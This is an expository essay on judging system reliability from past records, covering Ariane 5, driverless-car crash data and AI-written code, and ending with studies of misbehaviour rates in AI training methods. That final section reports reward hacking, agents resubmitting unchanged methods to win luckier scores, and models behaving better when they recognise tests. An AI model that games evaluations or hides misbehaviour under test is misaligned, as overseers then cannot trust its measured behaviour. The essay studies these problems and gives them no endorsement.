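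Two separate pieces of evidence can also fail together. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a safety case with two "legs": a system passes 4,602 tests, and engineers verify that it meets its specification. Both legs support the claim that the system's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³. The verification is worthless if the specification is wrong, and the tests are worthless if the oracle, which judges the outputs, is wrong. People often base the oracle on the specification, so a mistake in the specification can invalidate both legs.

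Littlewood and Wright built a Bayesian network to measure the effect. In one example, the assessor gives the specification an 80% chance of being correct and assumes that verification never passes a faulty system if the specification is correct. If she believes the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, her doubt about the claim after both legs succeed is 0.02%. If she instead believes the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, and nothing else changes, her doubt is 9.8%, over 400 times higher.

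With less extreme beliefs, a second leg helps to varying degrees. In one example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a useful improvement, though multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. In another example, verification alone leaves 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%. A developer might reasonably decide that such a small improvement over testing alone isn't worth the price of a formal proof.

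Good test results can even reduce an assessor's confidence. In an example that Littlewood and Wright found by computer search, the assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. She had expected the system to be good enough but not fault-free, with a pfd of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, so a working oracle should have reported about seven failures. Seeing none makes her doubt the oracle, which in turn makes her doubt the specification. Doubts about independence had a similar effect on Salako and Zhao's assessors. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would lead to this.

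The survival formula has the same weakness, since a wrong specification can undermine both the belief in fault-freeness and the clean tests. Suppose the assessor sees a 5% chance that the specification is wrong, and assumes that if it is, the system will pass every test and then fail in use. With F at 0.9, her worst-case probability that the system survives as many demands again drops from 97.4% to about 92%. More tests with the same oracle can't raise it above 95%. She would do better to ask engineers who haven't read the specification to work out, from the physics of the plant, what the system should do in a few hundred of the test cases. She could then compare their answers with the oracle's.

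## When the system, its use or the method changes

Every calculation that relies on a method's record depends on the assumption that the new system is drawn from the same population as the old ones. The record can't confirm this, because it contains only the old systems. An assessor has to argue for it from what she knows about how the systems were built and where they will run.

Zhao and colleagues (2018) think the argument can be quite convincing for a product line, where the team, tools, working conditions and kind of problem stay the same. If the products still differ in reliability, the differences come from accidents that nobody can track systematically, such as a tired reviewer missing a line, and it is reasonable to treat those as chance.

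### Choosing the comparison

A record can mislead before anything has changed, because someone has to decide which systems belong in it. Suppose a firm has built 30 systems and ten of them have failed. It can truthfully list ten that have never failed, and the formula for counting good systems then gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of bad ones, with 95% confidence, although the real share is a third. This can happen without dishonesty, because firms tend to withdraw their worst products and forget about them. An assessor can guard against it by asking for a list of everything the method has produced, including withdrawn products, before asking how any of them performed.

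Customers also don't report every failure. If the supplier hears about only half of the systems that fail, ten clean records show that at most 52% of systems are bad, instead of at most 26%. Zhao and colleagues add that an assessor may believe some products' clean records more than others' because they trust the failure reports for those products more.

The third danger is using a class so broad that it hides differences the assessor already knows about. Suppose developers have built 100 systems to the same standard. Experienced firms built 90, of which one was bad, and newcomers built ten, of which four were bad. Overall, 5% of the systems were bad, but a newcomer who quotes that figure hides the fact that 40% of newcomers' systems were bad.

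Narrower classes fit better but contain fewer systems. With four bad systems out of the newcomers' ten, the 95% confidence interval for their share of bad systems runs from 12% to 74%. An assessor can't avoid this trade-off, but she can group systems separately when she has good reason to think the difference between them matters.

### Changed use: Ariane 5

The same system can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another because it meets a different mix of demands. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, write the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as a sum over types of demand:

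pfd = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + …

Each t is the share of demands of one type, and each q is the chance that the system fails on a demand of that type. Suppose a system fails on one in 100,000 ordinary demands and one in 100 hard ones. If 0.1% of demands are hard, its pfd is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the system moves to a plant where 10% are hard, its pfd rises to about 10⁻³, 50 times higher, even though the system has not changed.

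An assessor who knows each q can recalculate the pfd for the new mix. But if a type of demand never arose in the old use, the old record contains no information about its q, however long the record is. This happened to the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movements. Engineers had taken its design, including the software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, as they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the engineers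 kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The alignment software calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to an integer. Years earlier, engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the velocity-related value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the value became too large to convert.

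The specification required the computer to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that a random hardware fault had caused it and the backup would take over. The backup ran the same software and had failed a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket broke up under the aerodynamic forces.

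Ariane 4's record was accurate, but even a thousand more successful flights would not have revealed this fault, because the value could not reach the limit on an Ariane 4 trajectory. The software was in effect free of the fault for that use, but it was certain to fail on Ariane 5's trajectory, where the value would exceed the limit.

Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals for the new trajectory while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. But the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against. In 1992, the partners also dropped a plan to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted that the reasons were technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane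 4 had validated the equipment.

The Ariane 4 record would not have qualified as evidence for Ariane 5 under the standard IEC 61508. According to Salako and colleagues, the standard allows "proven in use" evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this rule excludes useful evidence, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. Their argument is reasonable for a pump controller that moves to a nearly identical plant, but less persuasive for Ariane 5, where the change in trajectory was large, deliberate and known to everyone involved.

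### A changed system: driverless cars

Developers update the software in driverless cars and move the cars to new places while the crash record is still building up. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a car causes a death, the redesign that follows could make the earlier data on deaths obsolete. A fleet's crash record is therefore an average over many releases, and it partly measures how well the company judges when a release is ready.

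Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles on 40 successive releases, with 5 million miles on each. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, each release would cause about 0.05 deaths. Even a release ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 58% chance of causing none. A record without deaths is therefore weak evidence about the safety of any one release, including the one now on the road.

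Serious injuries are more common, so they reveal a bad release sooner. At a human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a release ten times worse than human drivers would have about ten in 5 million miles, and the company would almost certainly notice. If none of the 40 releases was that bad, the company can be 95% confident that its process produces such a release less than 7.2% of the time. This is useful evidence about the next update, though weaker than 200 million good miles might suggest.

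Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a possible reason for assessors to treat the crash rate as constant across software updates. Many cars have simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without machine learning. If these subsystems determine the crash rate, updates to the rest of the software may hardly affect it. The researchers call this only a first approximation, because each update also changes the mistakes that the safety subsystem has to catch.

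They also warn against judging safety by how often a human test driver has to take over. The number of takeovers may fall because the software has improved, but also because test drivers trust the improved software more, pay less attention and miss some of the occasions when they should take over.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Kusano and colleagues calculated the human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven, and sorted crashes into eleven types. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

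Waymo has driven much further since then. Quartz (2026) reports more than 220 million miles by March 2026 in five cities, with 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. Waymo also publishes its rates by city, and an earlier edition gave these figures for crashes with serious injuries or worse, per million miles:

| Location | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.01 | 0.21 |
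| Phoenix | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, show a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the comparison was with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

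This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the reduction. At the benchmark rate of 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 12 serious-injury crashes in 56.7 million miles, so an 85% reduction means Waymo had about two. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be as small as roughly 40%. The later miles make a reduction that small much less plausible.

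The record is still too short to show that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Human drivers would cause only about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this.

The record also comes from a limited range of roads. Quartz mentions analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark for San Francisco is almost four times the one for Phoenix, so conditions differ a lot even between these cities. Waymo compares its cars with local drivers, which accounts for such differences among the cities in the table but not for conditions in a city where it has yet to drive.

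The overall reduction in crashes also depends on which types of crash are common where the cars drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on the mix of crashes that automated driving systems (ADS) have, reports that Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. If the cars avoided 96% of intersection crashes but only 50% of the rest, the overall reduction would be 73% in a city where half of human drivers' crashes happen at intersections, but 55% in a region where only a tenth do. Waymo could use its figures for each type of crash to make a rough forecast for a new city, as long as its cars have already met the main hazards there. Driving in Phoenix and Los Angeles, for example, provides no evidence of how the cars handle a snowstorm.

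### Claims that the new version is no worse

A developer who updates a system usually believes the new version is at least as good as the old one. Salako and colleagues at City University in London and the University of Liverpool studied how much an assessor can conclude from that belief. They call the old situation A and the new one B, and the change between them may be in the system or in its use. They give six examples of reasons to think B is no worse than A, along with reasons to doubt it.

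| Why B should be no worse than A | Why it might be worse |
|---|---|
| Developers built B to the same specification with better methods | B may be an unusually poor product of the better methods, or A an unusually good product of the old ones |
| B is A with known defects fixed | Fixes sometimes introduce new faults |
| B is A with an extra safety monitor | Adding safety equipment has occasionally made systems less safe |
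| A was a test with extra demands that strain the hardware, and B is normal use | The test generator may be faulty, or the engineers may have misjudged which demands are hard |
| A was a test with extra demands that tripped up earlier systems' software, and B is normal use | Those demands are harder only on average, so they may not be hard for this system |
| A commercial component moves from a demanding use to an easier one | The new use may be harder for this component than for others of its kind |

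The assessor can use the history of similar changes to estimate how large the doubt should be. If one in 50 of a company's bug fixes has made the product less reliable, the assessor should have at least a 2% doubt about the next fix. Few companies can measure this rate directly, because it takes a lot of use to tell whether a new version is slightly less reliable than the old one.

Zhao and colleagues considered a driverless car in their 2020 paper. An assessor is 90% sure that version A is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths per mile. Using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), she needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that A is at least as safe as human drivers. After A has driven those miles, the developer replaces it with version B.

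If she is certain that B is no worse, all of A's miles count for B, and B needs none of its own. If she is 99% sure, B has to drive another 19 million miles without a death. If she is only 80% sure, B needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed, so A's success seems to put B at a disadvantage.

This is because the assessor was 90% confident that A was extremely safe, but she believes only that B is probably no worse than A. If she also has independent grounds for thinking that B meets the safety goal, such as a fresh analysis of its safety subsystem, she should say so. Salako and colleagues found that stating this belief for both versions can noticeably increase the final confidence.

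The formula behind these figures shows what the worst case looks like. Let θ be her belief that A meets its goal, φ her belief that B is no worse than A, and p the human death rate per mile. The worst prior divides the probability among three possibilities:

- Both versions meet the goal, with probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both versions are just short of being as safe as human drivers, with probability 1 − θ.
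- A is almost perfectly safe but B is just short of being as safe as human drivers, with probability 1 − φ.

Miles without a death on A soon make the second possibility unlikely, since each version then has a death rate of about p. But they are only weak evidence against the third, in which A is excellent. With φ at 99%, the formula requires no miles on B if A has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles without a death. Beyond 14 billion, B needs miles of its own again, because such a long record suggests that A is even better than its goal, which the worst prior allows only under the third possibility.

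Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes an almost perfect A makes B likely to be bad. They agree that experience wouldn't usually support this belief, but point out that the assessor hasn't ruled it out. They suggest treating a strange worst case as a prompt to look for evidence the assessor has left out. They also warn against trying several ways of stating the beliefs and keeping the one that gives the best result.

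For a company that updates its cars every few weeks, the difference between 80% and 99% matters far more than another few million miles on the old version. The company would probably learn more by replaying every past crash and near miss in simulation with the new software, because a regression would show that the update had made something worse.

### A changed method: AI-written code

If a firm has built ten good systems and lets an AI model write most of the code for the eleventh, it has changed its method, even if the staff, the standard and the customer are the same. If the same engineers still analyse the hazards, write the requirements and run the final tests, the old record is a reason to trust that work. But it is no longer direct evidence of how many faults enter the code, or how many of them the reviewers catch.

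The barrier model multiplies the faults developers add by the fraction each check misses. It shows why better code may not be enough. Suppose a firm's programmers write 100,000 lines a year with ten faults per thousand lines. Reviewers catch 60% of the faults, and tests catch 80% of the rest. The firm then starts using an AI model that makes eight faults per thousand lines but doubles the amount of code. The reviewers now have half as much time per line, so they catch 40%.

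| | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written per year | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Faults added | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Left after review | 400 | 960 |
| Left after testing | 80 | 192 |
| Left per thousand lines | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The AI model writes better code than the programmers did, but the code now enters service with a fifth more faults per thousand lines, and the total number of faults has more than doubled. These numbers are invented, and a firm that gave its reviewers more time or better tools could get the opposite result. But a firm that measured only the quality of the first draft would miss such an increase.

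The checks may also become less independent. If the same AI model writes the code and the tests, it can misread a requirement the same way both times, and the faulty code will pass the tests. In the example, if this meant the tests caught only 50% of the remaining faults, 480 would be left instead of 192. A test oracle based on a wrong specification causes a similar problem. Having people or a different model write the tests should help somewhat.

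The coding agents that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment did better overall than the students, which is some reason for optimism about AI-written code. But the agents wrote small programs to a precise specification, and it would take much more evidence to be 99% sure that an aircraft supplier's next product will be no worse than the ones its experienced engineers wrote by hand.

Firms that adopt AI tools can quickly count how many changes their programmers merge into the product and how many they later revert. These counts are useful but easy to misread. If merged changes rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a month and 2% are reverted both before and after, the rate is stable but the number of reverted changes has tripled from 20 to 60. The rate can even fall without any improvement if the AI model splits the same work into smaller changes. Reverts also reflect only the problems that someone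 noticed, usually soon after the change, so a fault that causes a failure once in ten years will almost never lead to a revert.

A firm may also find it hard to build up a new record. If a project takes two years and the supplier replaces its AI model every six months, the firm will use four models on that project and four others on the next. By the strict test of similarity, it may never have even two products from the same method. Developers of AI models have a similar difficulty when they change how they train each one.

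The best response is probably to build the record around the parts of the method that stay the same. A firm could keep the same independent test team, give it the same time per thousand lines of code, and plant known faults in each product to measure what share the team finds. If the team keeps finding 90% of them while the AI models change, its record is still evidence about the next product, although only for faults like the planted ones.

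### Signs that a record has stopped applying

The easiest check is to compare the range of conditions in the old record with that in the new use. For every speed, temperature, running time or rate of input that the software handles, engineers can list the highest value it has met in service and the highest it will meet in the new use. Horizontal velocity would have stood out on such a list for Ariane 5. Engineers can also list any code that no longer has a purpose, and any safeguard left out because someone argued that a value could never get too high. The Inquiry Board wanted suppliers of critical equipment to state such limits on its use.

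Changes in staff and workload are also easy to check. If half of the reviewers have left, or each now covers twice as much code, the old detection rates no longer apply. A sudden drop in failure reports is suspect if use hasn't dropped too, because customers may have stopped reporting.

Once the new system is running, its failures can show that the old record no longer describes it. A new type of failure is often a clearer sign than a change in the total number of failures. If a fleet's crashes at intersections halve while its collisions with parked vehicles double, the overall rate may stay the same even though the software behaves quite differently.

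The total number of crashes can be informative too, but only after enough driving. Suppose a fleet has averaged one crash per million miles, then has six in the first two million miles after an update. The chance of at least six at the old rate is less than 2%, so the company should stop relying on the old record and consider going back to the previous version. But if the cars have driven only 100,000 miles since the update, there is a 74% chance of seeing no crashes even if the crash rate has tripled. In the meantime, the company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first.

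## Measured misbehaviour rates of AI training methods

AI developers can repeat a whole development with only the method changed, which Littlewood thought hardly any software firm could afford to do. A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure and produces one model. For a small model, a run can take half an hour on a single processor, so researchers can train hundreds of models and count how often each one misbehaves.

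Most of these experiments concern post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model that only predicts text into an assistant by giving it examples of good answers or rewarding the answers they prefer. The misbehaviour rate is the share of test cases or conversations in which a model does some specified thing it shouldn't, such as lying to a user. Researchers measure this rate on one model with one set of tests, so it is evidence about the training method only if another run of the same method would produce a model with a similar rate.

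### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent post-training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and receive a score from a separate evaluator that used three to five public benchmarks.

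On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved got zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers held back one more benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

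For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, models trained with the agents' top method scored better than the original model on this hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced misbehaviour in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour in another and a grader scores the worst response. Because each of these methods worked on a second model, the results are evidence about the methods and not just the models the agents trained.

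Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used each idea to train a model with three random seeds, which fix the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average.

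But the people got only one attempt, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of 3 percentage points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it really was. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The top method's result on the hidden benchmark doesn't have this bias, because nobody used that benchmark to pick it.

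Some agents tried to exploit the random error. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

The new methods also made all ten final models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but it could reliably detect only large drops, and all ten models passed. A developer who looked only at the misbehaviour rates would miss this decline.

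In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten problems. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent's version needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the researchers chose it using the same kind of audit. The result applies mostly to that one model, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

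In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues worry that such agents could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reduced this risk by setting the benchmarks in advance, but that works only for misbehaviour people already know how to measure.

### Predicting misbehaviour from the training data

A developer with records of many training runs might hope to predict how the next one will turn out. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a narrower set of examples. For each combination of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, they asked whether fine-tuning the model on the dataset would make the misbehaviour more common. They included some datasets with a narrow flaw, such as overconfident financial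 predictions, because training on such data can also make a model misbehave in unrelated ways.

They measured each kind of misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer, and had the model answer every question 20 times. Almost any fine-tuning shifts the rates a little. They therefore also trained the models on six harmless datasets, such as questions about geography, and counted a misbehaviour as having emerged only if its rate rose significantly and by more than:

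average harmless shift + K × standard deviation of the harmless shifts

They set K separately for each model so that harmless data would raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

Their forecaster works before anyone trains the model. One AI model samples the dataset and reports on its flaws, and another rates how strongly those flaws would push a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with the initial misbehaviour rate of the model to be trained and how often that misbehaviour emerged in earlier runs. The researchers fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, using datasets left out of the fitting.

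Given one case in which misbehaviour emerged and one in which it did not, the forecaster gave the higher risk to the right case about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A forecast based only on how often each kind of misbehaviour had emerged before scored 71%. Leading AI models that simply read some of the data and gave a probability scored between 48% and 65%. The record of earlier runs was therefore useful, but reading the new data made the forecasts considerably more accurate.

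The researchers also analysed why misbehaviour emerged in some training runs and not others. The kind of misbehaviour, and the separate effects of the dataset and the model on it, explained about 60% of the variation. The other 40% came from particular pairings of model and data, or from noise. A dataset that was harmless for ten models could therefore still cause misbehaviour in an eleventh.

A small change to the data can also reverse the outcome. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which developers train a model on many documents about good behaviour before they fine-tune it. Their models chose ships for trade routes. In one experiment, the model trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, totalling 190 million tokens (words or parts of words). It then trained on 8,192 examples in which following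 the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

When the researchers gave the model cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions answered correctly about the charter and endorsed it about equally, so asking about their principles alone would not have revealed the difference.

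Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity in three base models and with different amounts of initial training, so it appears to be a weakness of the method. An assessor applying a method's record to a new model should probably treat even a 2% change in the training data as a possible change of method.

### The same measurements on successive models

When developers release a model, they often publish a "system card" describing how they tested it. OpenAI's cards include results on what it calls Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Running the same kind of test on each new model can show whether it handles these cases better than earlier models did, but not how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

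In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

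When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time across all 20 categories. For forbidden content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Its predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

The simplest prediction from the record is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this prediction in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Many rates had hardly changed since the previous model, so the old figures were still accurate. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI could not have identified from the record which rates would stay about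 the same.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting the reward system that had first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how software tools responded to the model. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

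These rates describe particular models and cover only part of their use. The researchers excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A fall in a rate from one model to the next doesn't isolate the effect of a training method, because a developer may change the data, the procedure and the underlying model at once. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than it did between successive models.

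### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured misbehaviour rate will be too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the tests, its measured rate is 4.6%. A new training method then makes it recognise 90% of them, and the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The method appears to have more than halved the misbehaviour, although the model behaves no better in real use.

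Developers could create this problem by accident. Chen, Lee and colleagues warn that developers who keep adding safety training after each failed test may fit the model to the tests, or even train it to hide its misbehaviour. They cite *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which Apollo Research and OpenAI studied models trained to reason about written safety rules before answering.

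Realistic tests reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues found that models showed far less of it in simulated conversations than in traditional tests, and about as much as in real use. In their experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, Chen, Wen and Kirchner instead rejected any training data that made the model more aware of being tested. Both precautions are sensible, but they depend on detecting the awareness, which is easiest when a model mentions it in its written reasoning.

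### Tests that resemble the training data

A model can also do well on tests because they are similar to its training examples. To check for this, Baines and colleagues wrote a charter of seven rules and fine-tuned models on examples of only five. Every model then followed those five almost perfectly, whether or not it had first trained on documents about the charter, so testing only those rules would have shown no benefit from the documents.

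The other two rules appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Training on the documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one model, but only from 26% to 37% in another. The improvement was smaller when the documents described the two rules instead of demonstrating them.

Similarly, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen, Lee and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a set of ordinary chat conversations. Models trained on the filtered data usually misbehaved less on the multiple-choice questions that the forecaster had learned to predict. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, the filtered data also gave the best result, but the difference was within the margin of error.

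Sometimes the misleading similarity is as trivial as length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that had learned to misbehave and seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples. Most of this quick recovery came from differences in response length in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again switch between good and bad behaviour.

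### Mistakes by automated graders

People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so researchers use AI models as graders. The graders' mistakes matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 replies are bad. The grader catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the good replies, another 999 replies. The measured rate is then 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate. If a better training method halves the number of bad replies, the measured rate falls by only 4%, and researchers could easily conclude that the method doesn't work.

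Comparisons between misbehaviour rates are usually safer to rely on than the absolute rates, provided the grader stays the same. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports misbehaviour in four models before and after fine-tuning, using a grader that scored each reply. The rates depended on the score threshold for misbehaviour, but the pattern of change after fine-tuning stayed the same when the researchers moved the threshold from 50 to 90.

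Williams and colleagues used the same graders to make their predictions and to check them after release, which can also hide the graders' mistakes. If a grader missed half of all deceptive replies both times, the prediction would still match the outcome. The results are good evidence that the simulation predicts what the graders will find, but people would have to check the replies separately to learn how much the graders miss.

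### The spread between training runs

Even with perfect tests and graders, two runs of the same method might produce models with different misbehaviour rates. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on each of two harmless question-and-answer datasets. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests.

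Fine-tuning made the models substantially more willing to help with such requests in every combination. In the most extreme case, however, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of them and the model from another fulfilled 82%. If the five models had been equally harmful, chance would typically have separated the highest and lowest rates by less than five points over 440 requests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of fine-tuning weakens safety, but a single run would have given only a rough estimate of how much.

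Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can also turn out differently each time. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which models could earn rewards on coding tasks by exploiting a loophole instead of solving the problem. They recorded the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers exploited the loophole. Runs with identical settings reached this point at different steps, so a developer who always stops at the same step could get a mostly honest model from one run and a cheating one from the next.

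Deng and colleagues also measured how well a few runs predict the rest. For each of eight sets of training settings, they used five of the ten runs to estimate when cheating typically began in the other five. The estimates were off by 23.5% on average. A simulator they had fitted to ten runs of a smaller model had an error of 11.3%.

In some studies, the effect of the method is much larger than the spread between runs. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a new safety training method reduced a measure of models' sensitivity to the prompt template from 23.8 to 11.9, with standard deviations of only 2.4 and 1.0 over three seeds. The main safety improvements in *DACE* (2026) were at least ten times larger than the spread between three runs, although the researchers repeated the training on only one of their models.

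*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a less reassuring example. It trained models to be either accurate or faithful to their stated reasoning, then measured how much their behaviour depended on that reasoning. Over three runs each, accuracy training scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and faithfulness training scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Faithfulness training did better on average, but with only one run of each method, accuracy training could have come out ahead.

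Some differences between trained models are not due to training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared models trained on the same data with different learning schedules. The differences in their alignment scores shrank as the researchers asked the models more questions, so much of the apparent variation was probably due to too little testing.

Training is expensive, so researchers rarely repeat it, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. For this reason, *SHARD* (2026) did not retrain all its models and instead had each of two trained models answer the same prompts five times. This is a reasonable check on how much a model's answers vary, but it doesn't show how another training run would turn out. Variation between training runs can be the larger source of error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which measured accuracy rather than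 misbehaviour, it was roughly twice the usual sampling error.

More test questions can't make up for having only one training run. Suppose a method's misbehaviour rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs, and the test adds a standard error of 2 points. With one trained model, the standard error of the method's estimated average rate is √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 points. Using ten times as many questions would reduce this only to about 4.0 points, while training four models and giving each the original test would reduce it to about 2.2.

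A few good runs also can't rule out an occasional bad one. By the formula for counting good systems, if a method has produced three models and all are good, it could still produce bad ones up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. With only one good model, the limit is 95%. This matters less to a developer who wants to release that model, since they can test it directly, but they have very little evidence that the next model trained the same way will be good.

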